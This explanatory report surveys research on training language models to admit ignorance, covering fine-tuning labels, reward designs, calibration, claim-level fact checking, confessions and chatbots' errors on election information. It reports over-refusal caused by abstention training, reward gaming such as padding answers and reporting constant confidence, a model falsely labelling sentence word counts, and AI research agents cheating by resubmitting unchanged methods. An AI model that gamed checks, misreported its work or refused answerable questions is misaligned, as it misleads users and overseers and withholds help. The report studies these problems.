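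It is harder to estimate how often models fail to use a sign of their own ignorance. This fault overlaps with lacking the knowledge, since a model can lack a fact, have some sign that it lacks it, and answer anyway. In Kim's experiment, models invited to admit uncertainty did so at least once on about eight in nine of the questions they never got right. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made nearly three-quarters fewer errors when it could abstain than when told to guess, so it could avoid most of them with information it already had. The remaining errors are harder to explain. Some may be confident mistakes based on a strong association, which even a probe has trouble detecting. In others, the model may have had a sign of its ignorance and still answered.

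## Teaching models by example to say "I don't know"

Many models have some sign that they are guessing, but they seldom act on it unless told they may. The simplest remedy is to show them examples of when to say "I don't know". Developers do this with *supervised fine-tuning*, a kind of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce sample replies to sample questions. Choosing which questions to answer with "I don't know" is hard because it depends on what the particular model has learned.

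### The procedure

Researchers start with several thousand questions that have known answers, usually trivia. They have the model answer each question several times, with some randomness, and check the results against the answer key. They pair the question with the correct answer if the model is right often enough, and with "I don't know" otherwise. Then they train the model on these pairs.

Suppose a small model answers five questions ten times each:

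| Question | Times right | Reply if one right answer is enough | Reply if all ten must be right |
|---|---:|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | Paris | Paris |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 9 | George Eliot | I don't know |
| What is the capital of Burkina Faso? | 4 | Ouagadougou | I don't know |
| Who composed *The Bartered Bride*? | 1 | Bedřich Smetana | I don't know |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know |

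Researchers have used both thresholds. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, accepted one right answer in ten attempts, while *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) mostly required the model to be right every time. The lenient rule trains the model to name Smetana even though it is usually wrong about him, and the strict one trains it to deny knowing who wrote *Middlemarch*. Yang and colleagues also tried writing a separate example for each attempt, so the question about Burkina Faso would appear four times with "Ouagadougou" and six times with "I don't know".

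### Why the labels must fit the model

These labels suit only the model that gave the answers. A larger model might answer everything in the table correctly except the birthday, and the strict labels would teach it to say "I don't know" to most of the questions it can answer. A smaller one might get only Paris right, and the lenient labels would teach it to name authors and composers it hasn't learned. Researchers therefore have to question every new model from scratch, which *KARL* (2026) counts among the method's main drawbacks.

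Labels can also go out of date during training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, then tested it again on multiple-choice exam questions. The probability it gave to the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Some "I don't know" labels written before training would therefore have become inaccurate. The share is probably well below 69%, because even a rise from 10% to 15% counted. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing a trial run like this first and leaving out the "I don't know" examples on which the model is improving.

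### Two early versions

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked the model each training question only once. They kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They tested this on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 single-task comparisons, but by more than three points in only three, all with the largest model.

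The models also declined 87–99% of questions that had no answer, such as questions about invented concepts, while the comparison models declined at most 35%. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Yang and colleagues measured both sides. Their *prudence score* is the share of "I don't know" replies among questions that neither the original model nor the trained one answered correctly. Their *over-conservativeness score* is the share of questions the original model got right that the trained one declines. They trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on others from the same set:

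| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| One label per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Answers with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One label per attempt | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Training worked better than the instruction alone, and two of the three trained versions also declined fewer questions that the original model had answered correctly. The accuracy figures are slightly too high, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer, even if the model also said it didn't know.

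Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the correct answer to every question, including the roughly 25% that the model could hardly have known. That version got only 87.7% right on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this effect in a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first tested the model on each fact many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups:

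- Highly known: the model's most likely answer was always right.
- Maybe known: it was sometimes right.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but a less likely answer sometimes was.
- Unknown: the model never gave the right answer.

They then trained the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others, but as it learned them, it got worse at answering new questions. A simple equation described its accuracy on these questions quite well:

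accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

Here "known" and "unknown" are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning both halves. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with kinds of facts absent from the training set, so learning where a place is can make a model worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company.

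They think the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no knowledge to support. Another possibility is that the new facts interfere with old ones. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to work by Kaplan and others. It fits one of Gekhman's results particularly well, since a habit of guessing shouldn't make a model forget what it knows. After long training on only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of questions about highly known facts, down from 95.6% earlier in training.

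Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". These are the results for a training set in which half the facts were unknown, converted to shares of all test questions:

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answer | Short | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Long | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
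| "I don't know" | Short | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Long | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With short training, the new labels reduced right answers by about 7 per 100 questions and wrong answers by about 35. A benchmark that counts only right answers would still rank the relabelled model lower.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provide more direct evidence that models learn a habit. They reasoned that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a training question, it can still reduce its errors by learning what the answers to such questions are usually like. To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options, in which the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C. When tested on new unfamiliar questions, the model split its guesses between B and C.

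In another experiment, they trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA. One learned the correct answer to every question, and it increasingly gave wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and increasingly said so. A third learned just as many "I don't know" replies, but for questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. It isn't enough, then, for a model to see plenty of refusals. They have to go with the questions it can't answer. (Children who were praised for saying "I don't know" also overused it, until researchers encouraged them to answer when they could.)

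### Refusing questions the model could answer

This kind of training often makes models refuse too much. Zhu and colleagues report that the basic method lowered a model's accuracy by more than a third on two question sets, from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer can hide this loss. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right before training, and does this afterwards:

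| Before training | Now right | Now wrong | Now declines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right (40) | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong (60) | 0 | 15 | 45 |

The model now answers 47 questions and gets 64% of them right, up from 40%. But it has lost a quarter of its earlier right answers, mostly by declining to answer. Its over-conservativeness score is 8/40, or 20%, and its prudence score is 45/60, or 75%. A developer needs both scores, because a model can get a perfect over-conservativeness score by always answering and a perfect prudence score by never answering.

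Zhu and colleagues partly blame conflicting labels. Two questions that are almost indistinguishable to the model can get opposite labels because it happened to answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) therefore left out the borderline cases. They used a linear probe to predict which questions the model would get right, and kept only the quarter of the training questions for which the probe's predictions were most confident.

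They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the questions it could and declined the rest. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B scored 77.1 with this method and 74.4 with R-Tuning, and Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 and 75.0. On SimpleQA, a harder test not used in training, Llama scored 30.7 and 25.4, and Qwen scored 21.7 and 21.0. Better labels help modestly, but most of the difficulty remains.

A model may also fail to decline when it should. In their study of false associations, Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline questions they had got wrong because they had no strong association with the subject. The models then declined only 28% of the questions they had got wrong because of a strong association, such as the one about Obama's birthplace. Even after training on questions of this second kind, they declined only 33% of new ones. This is probably because these errors have little in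 common inside the model, so it has no general pattern to learn.

### Longer answers

Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, because R-Tuning also helped on a question set the models had not trained on. But when Yang and colleagues moved from TriviaQA to a different set of factual questions, the over-conservativeness of their most prudent version rose from 15.9% to 24.4%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that saw an instruction to admit ignorance in only half of its training prompts. Without the instruction in its test prompts, the model never correctly declined an unanswerable question. It had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognize when it lacked an answer.

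A model may know only some of the facts needed for a long answer, so declining the whole request would withhold the ones it knows. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) applies the labels to parts of an answer. The researchers split the model's own draft into separate claims or steps, and a larger model checks them against a reference. For biographies, they delete the false claims. In mathematics, where each step depends on the last, they cut the answer at the first error and write "Unsure from here".

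A developer can make the model more cautious by collecting several drafts for each question and building the training example from one of the worst. With a cautious setting, Llama3-70B's share of correct statements rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, medicine and code, but its answers were only about half as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. The model was trained on examples from all four fields, so the result doesn't show that restraint learned on trivia carries over to those fields.

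Becker and colleagues started with about 3,500 ordinary requests to a chatbot and replies written by people. They split each reply into claims and asked the untrained model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each factual claim, twice each. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, they removed the claim from the reply. They then trained the model on what was left and asked it for biographies of 500 people:

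| Version of Qwen3 4B | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on the original replies | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| Trained on the edited replies | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |
| The company's own chat version | 6,100 | 4,000 | 243 |

Editing the replies removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. The company's version made many more supported claims and refused about as often. However, it also had far more training of other kinds, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the method.

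Becker and colleagues then varied only what share of the claims in the training replies the model could recall. Every version was trained on the same 302 refusals. The model later refused 214 of the 500 biographies when it could recall all the factual claims in the other replies, but 13 when it could recall only half of them. This supports Kang's account, since examples of refusing did little good when the other examples taught the model to state things it didn't know.

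The edited replies also made the model refuse requests that need little knowledge. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative writing tasks.

### Reasoning and agents

Training a model to reason at length can make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

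In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found something similar when they tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Of these questions, 300 were about things that the game's wiki described only after March 2025, such as copper horse armour. The researchers ran 13 of the models both with and without extended reasoning. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of the 13 and increased it in none.

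In many cases where models stopped abstaining, they instead denied that the thing existed. They sometimes did this even with documents to consult. Qwen3 32B, for example, had wiki passages about other kinds of horse armour, but replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give no protection. The instructions hadn't warned the models that the game might have changed, which could have encouraged such replies. Counting these denials as abstentions would change the finding about reasoning, but Thakur and colleagues have good reason not to, because a model whose information stops at a certain date has no grounds for saying that something doesn't exist today.

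An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, has to recognise when a task is impossible. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) created impossible versions of solvable tasks by changing their setting. They then repeatedly revised the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions, in response to the agent's failures. On new tasks, correct abstention rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completion of possible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%. Caution therefore doesn't always reduce useful work. But the gain came from changing the harness, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that learned to abstain on trivia would also abstain as an agent.

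### Looking things up

A model can also search a collection of documents before it answers, a method called *retrieval*. The documents give it grounds for claims it couldn't otherwise support, and it can cite them so that readers can check its claims. In the *Minecraft* study, one search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. It also raised correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 17.1% to 56.4%, perhaps because the models could detect that the documents didn't contain the answer.

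But retrieval doesn't teach a model when to decline to answer. When Thakur and colleagues let the models search up to twice more, correct abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy barely changed. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, at first correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer, so a citation would have led the reader to a real page about the wrong creature.

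Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The most cautious, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. None of the three balanced answering and abstaining clearly better than the best ordinary model.

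## Rewarding accurate confidence and penalising confident errors

To teach a model by example when to say "I don't know", researchers have to decide in advance which questions it should decline. Reinforcement learning makes this unnecessary. The model writes its own answers, a checker (usually a program or another language model) gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the model gets better at some kind of question during training, more of its attempts score highly, so the training adjusts to the model's current ability, which fixed labels can't do.

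What the model learns depends on what the checker rewards. To discourage unsupported claims, researchers have tried scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer, rewarding accurate statements of confidence, and checking long answers one claim at a time. All of these help, but a model can score well on any of them without becoming more truthful.

### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

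Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a right final answer and nothing else. In a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer with the rest of the group:

relative reward = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive relative reward become more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. It is right once, wrong five times and says "I don't know" twice. Before the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change any signs, the replies compare with the average like this:

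| Reply | Two-level reward | Compared with average | Three-level reward | Compared with average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right (1) | +1 | +1.75 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Wrong (5) | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" (2) | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |

With two reward levels, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Only an attempt can earn the higher reward, so the model learns to attempt every question. If all eight replies are wrong or "I don't know", they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

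In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the two-level reward. When it had no documents to consult, the model said "I don't know" to about 15% of factual questions before training and to none afterwards.

Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming also seem to make more factual errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared two such models with similar models that don't reason at length. In long answers, a web search supported 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3. For QwQ-32B the figure was 38%, compared with 51% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the rewards caused the difference.

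### Scoring "I don't know" between right and wrong

TruthRL uses the three-level reward in the table. As on a benchmark that deducts one point for each error, answering raises the expected score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is above 50%. Unlike a benchmark, TruthRL uses the score to update the model directly.

In the group comparison, too, "I don't know" scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In the example above, the group contains a right answer and "I don't know" still gains, though less than the right answer does. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite correct to describe any group that contains a right answer as discouraging abstention.

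They trained their models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
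| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With the three-level reward, the model gave about six fewer right answers per 100 questions without documents, and eight fewer with them, than with the two-level reward. It also gave 43 fewer wrong answers without documents and 29 fewer with them. The two-level model answered many questions that the three-level model declined, but only about one in eight of these additional answers was right without documents, and one in five with them. The three-level model therefore seems to have declined mostly the questions it should have. Qwen2.5-7B, the other main model, gave about ten fewer right answers per 100 questions with the three-level reward in both conditions.

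The habit also carried over to mathematics better than one learned from examples. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model trained with three levels answered 84.6% correctly and declined to answer 2.7%. A version fine-tuned to say "I don't know" on questions it had never answered correctly declined 91.3%, an extreme case of the over-refusal that such training can cause.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving "I don't know" a reward other than zero. If it earns *a* points, answering pays only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2:

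| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that zero is best, but they judged the three versions by right answers minus wrong ones, a score that also counts "I don't know" as zero. Someone who thought "I don't know" was worth half a point would prefer the most cautious version, by 51.6 to 49.2. So the best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the experiment can't determine.

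The checker matters at least as much. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked the answers with a rule-based program, the trained model said "I don't know" about 96% of the time and got almost nothing right. The program probably rejected right answers that it didn't recognise. If a checker rejects 40% of right answers, a model's answer has to be more than 83% likely to be right before answering earns a higher average reward than saying "I don't know". If the checker rejects half of them, answering never earns a higher average reward.

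A lenient checker creates the opposite problem. If it accepts "some time in the autumn" as the answer to a question about a birthday, the model can get the full reward for a vague answer. The model may also learn to phrase guesses so that the checker classifies them as abstentions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

With three levels, a developer fixes one threshold for every user. A model that states its confidence leaves the decision to the reader, who may accept a 60% chance of error about a film but not about a drug. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both an answer and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be right. Their reward is:

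reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The second term is the squared gap that the Brier score averages. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
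| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Claiming certainty costs 0.40 on average, and the honest figure costs 0.24. False modesty is no better than bluffing, since a stated confidence of 0.2 also costs 0.40. In general, if the true chance is *p*:

average penalty = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model can't change the first part once it has chosen an answer, and the second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

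A proper scoring rule isn't enough by itself, because a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of zero and receive no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, allow this. Adding *c* to the reward prevents it. An honest model's average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

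This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The common logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. If it replaced the squared gap, the honest 60% answer would score about −0.07, which is less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer given with no confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also trained a version on mathematics. The table gives the accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) of each version:

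| Training questions | Reward | Right | ECE | Right on other kinds of question | ECE on those |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reading | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reading | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

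(The first row gives the untrained model's results on the reading questions and the six other sets used with them.)

The new reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kind of question the model had trained on. On other kinds, accuracy was slightly higher after training on reading and slightly lower after training on mathematics. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers told a model trained on correctness to think about its uncertainty, its ECE on the reading questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

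The ECE of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the model could have reached zero by always stating 62% confidence. That would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 it achieved. Its confidence did help somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, but a reader using it to decide which answers to check would still miss many errors. On unfamiliar kinds of question its confidence was off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

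Giving the same confidence for every question is also the easiest way to game this reward. A model that is right on 10% of its training questions can always report 10% confidence and lose an average of only 0.09 per question. It would then report far too little confidence on easier questions. To discourage this, developers need training questions that vary in difficulty, and they should check the AUROC as well as the ECE.

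Wei and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will keep producing false answers if it always answers. But an answer with a stated confidence of 10% is only an acknowledged guess. It becomes a problem if the reader doesn't see the stated confidence, for example because someone copied the answer without it.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography may contain dozens of claims, so a single verdict on the whole answer gives a model little to learn from. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead used VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and uses a language model to decide whether the results support it.

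Goodfire objected that checking facts is too slow for reinforcement learning, and the original VeriScore did need about two minutes per answer. The researchers reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, though the checker used 32 powerful processors.

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that the search supports can score higher by saying less. The researchers used a similar reward, *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total. Suppose a model is sure of nine facts about someone. If it states only those, it earns 9/10, or 0.90. If it makes 50 claims in total, of which 40 are right, it earns 40/51, or 0.78, even though the reader learns much more.

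They therefore considered two additions, one for the number of supported claims and one for relevance:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

With λ at 0.1 and the last term left out, the longer answer in the example would score slightly higher, 1.16 to 1.13. The relevance term is needed because a model can also pad an answer with true statements about something else. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

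The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's:

| What the reward included | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
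| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with much weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o rated the answers from the version with the highest share of supported claims lowest, because that version had learned to pad. The researchers chose the version trained with rewards for support and relevance. It halved the number of unsupported claims and added five or six supported ones per answer, so the answers didn't lose detail. It still made about 11 claims per answer that the search didn't support.

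Rewarding support alone didn't make the answers less detailed in this comparison. The expected loss of detail came earlier, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own best-supported drafts and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

The checker can also be wrong. A web search may find nothing on an obscure fact, or find a page that repeats a common error. A model trained against one checker may also learn its quirks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using different checking models for training and final testing, but both used the same basic method. No people checked the results, which would have cost about $4 per answer.

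Even a perfect checker of this kind would reward a lucky guess as much as a fact the model knows. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to bring the reward closer to the model's own knowledge. The researchers checked claims against Wikipedia, then fine-tuned smaller models on the verdicts to judge new claims without looking anything up. Such a judge may be better at recognising what a model could plausibly know, but its training labels still record only whether each claim was true.

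The follow-up paper *Only Say What You Know* (2026) builds calibration into the writing of long answers and compares this approach with the VeriScore reward and a simpler yes-or-no reward based on retrieved documents. A yes-or-no reward is harder to inflate with padding, but it can strongly push a model towards short answers. If a single error loses the reward and each claim has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward about 35% of the time, and one with 20 claims only about 12%.

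### A separate report on the model's own conduct

All of these rewards penalise only the errors the checker notices, so they encourage a model to hide its errors, much as children who expected punishment were more likely to lie about peeking. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this by scoring a model's admission of an error separately from the error itself.

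The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, which they call a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession's content does not affect the reward for the main answer.

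In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had difficulty counting exactly, so it approximated the lengths. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted the words. These labels were unsupported claims that could easily have fooled a careless checker. The model wrote in its confession that it had failed to meet the requirement.

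In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure appears to be a share of all the tests, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of those cases.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak checker that it could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the checker, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same checker scored them. By the end of training, the confessions reported nearly all of the model's failures. OpenAI attributes this to the truth being easier to produce than a false story good enough to pass. This may not hold for models that are better at inventing stories.

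A model could in principle game this reward by confessing to everything, although the reward model also counts false confessions as errors. A bigger limitation is that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, when the model didn't detect its own mistake. Confessions are therefore much more likely to expose a guess when the model has some sign that it is guessing than a confident error based on a misleading association. Confessions also don't prevent either kind of error, because the user still receives the original answer.

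### Letting AI agents look for better training

These designs involve many choices, such as the size of each reward and the mix of questions, which researchers have mostly tested by hand. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time worked for up to two days, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and sharing the results.

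They worked on ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. Two others are directly relevant here. Hallucination, as the researchers use the term, was making claims that a supplied document doesn't support. Concealing uncertainty was answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five tests at once. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

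share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, which should stop a model from doing well by refusing everything.

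The best methods reduced all ten failures, and for each failure the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. To stop the model concealing uncertainty, the agents first fine-tuned it on examples, then switched to training on preferences between answers when that worked better. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that rewards worked better than fixed labels. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained the target model on its own outputs, which helps keep the training suited to what that model knows.

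Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the agents. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score partly reflects luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

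Some agents tried to exploit this luck. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but an agent that optimises a truthfulness score has the same incentive to exploit the score's weaknesses as the model it is training.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automatic audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers didn't test whether any of the gains would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, where rewarding only correctness could bring the guessing back.

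### How often chatbots are still wrong

Commercial models have been slow to abstain even on questions where a wrong answer does more harm than none. Wei and colleagues gave four sets of factual questions to two OpenAI models from 2025 and to Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly large open model, before and after training with the three-level reward. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong:

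| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, three-level reward | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% | 29.9 |

GPT-5 had the best score because it had more knowledge, though it was wrong more often than the trained Llama model. OpenAI's models have improved since then, but GPT-5.6 Sol still gives overconfident answers about documents.

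Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a more practical test involving the American midterm elections of November 2026. The study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's search suggestions, so nothing in the questions encouraged a chatbot to admit uncertainty.

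In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the study had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar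 answers. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers election questions.

In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. The lower figure in October doesn't show that the chatbots had improved, because the September figure includes incomplete answers.

These figures also aren't rates of unsupported claims, because they include wrong answers that have a source, such as last year's deadline repeated from an official page. A reward for abstaining won't help much with those errors, because the page looks reliable.

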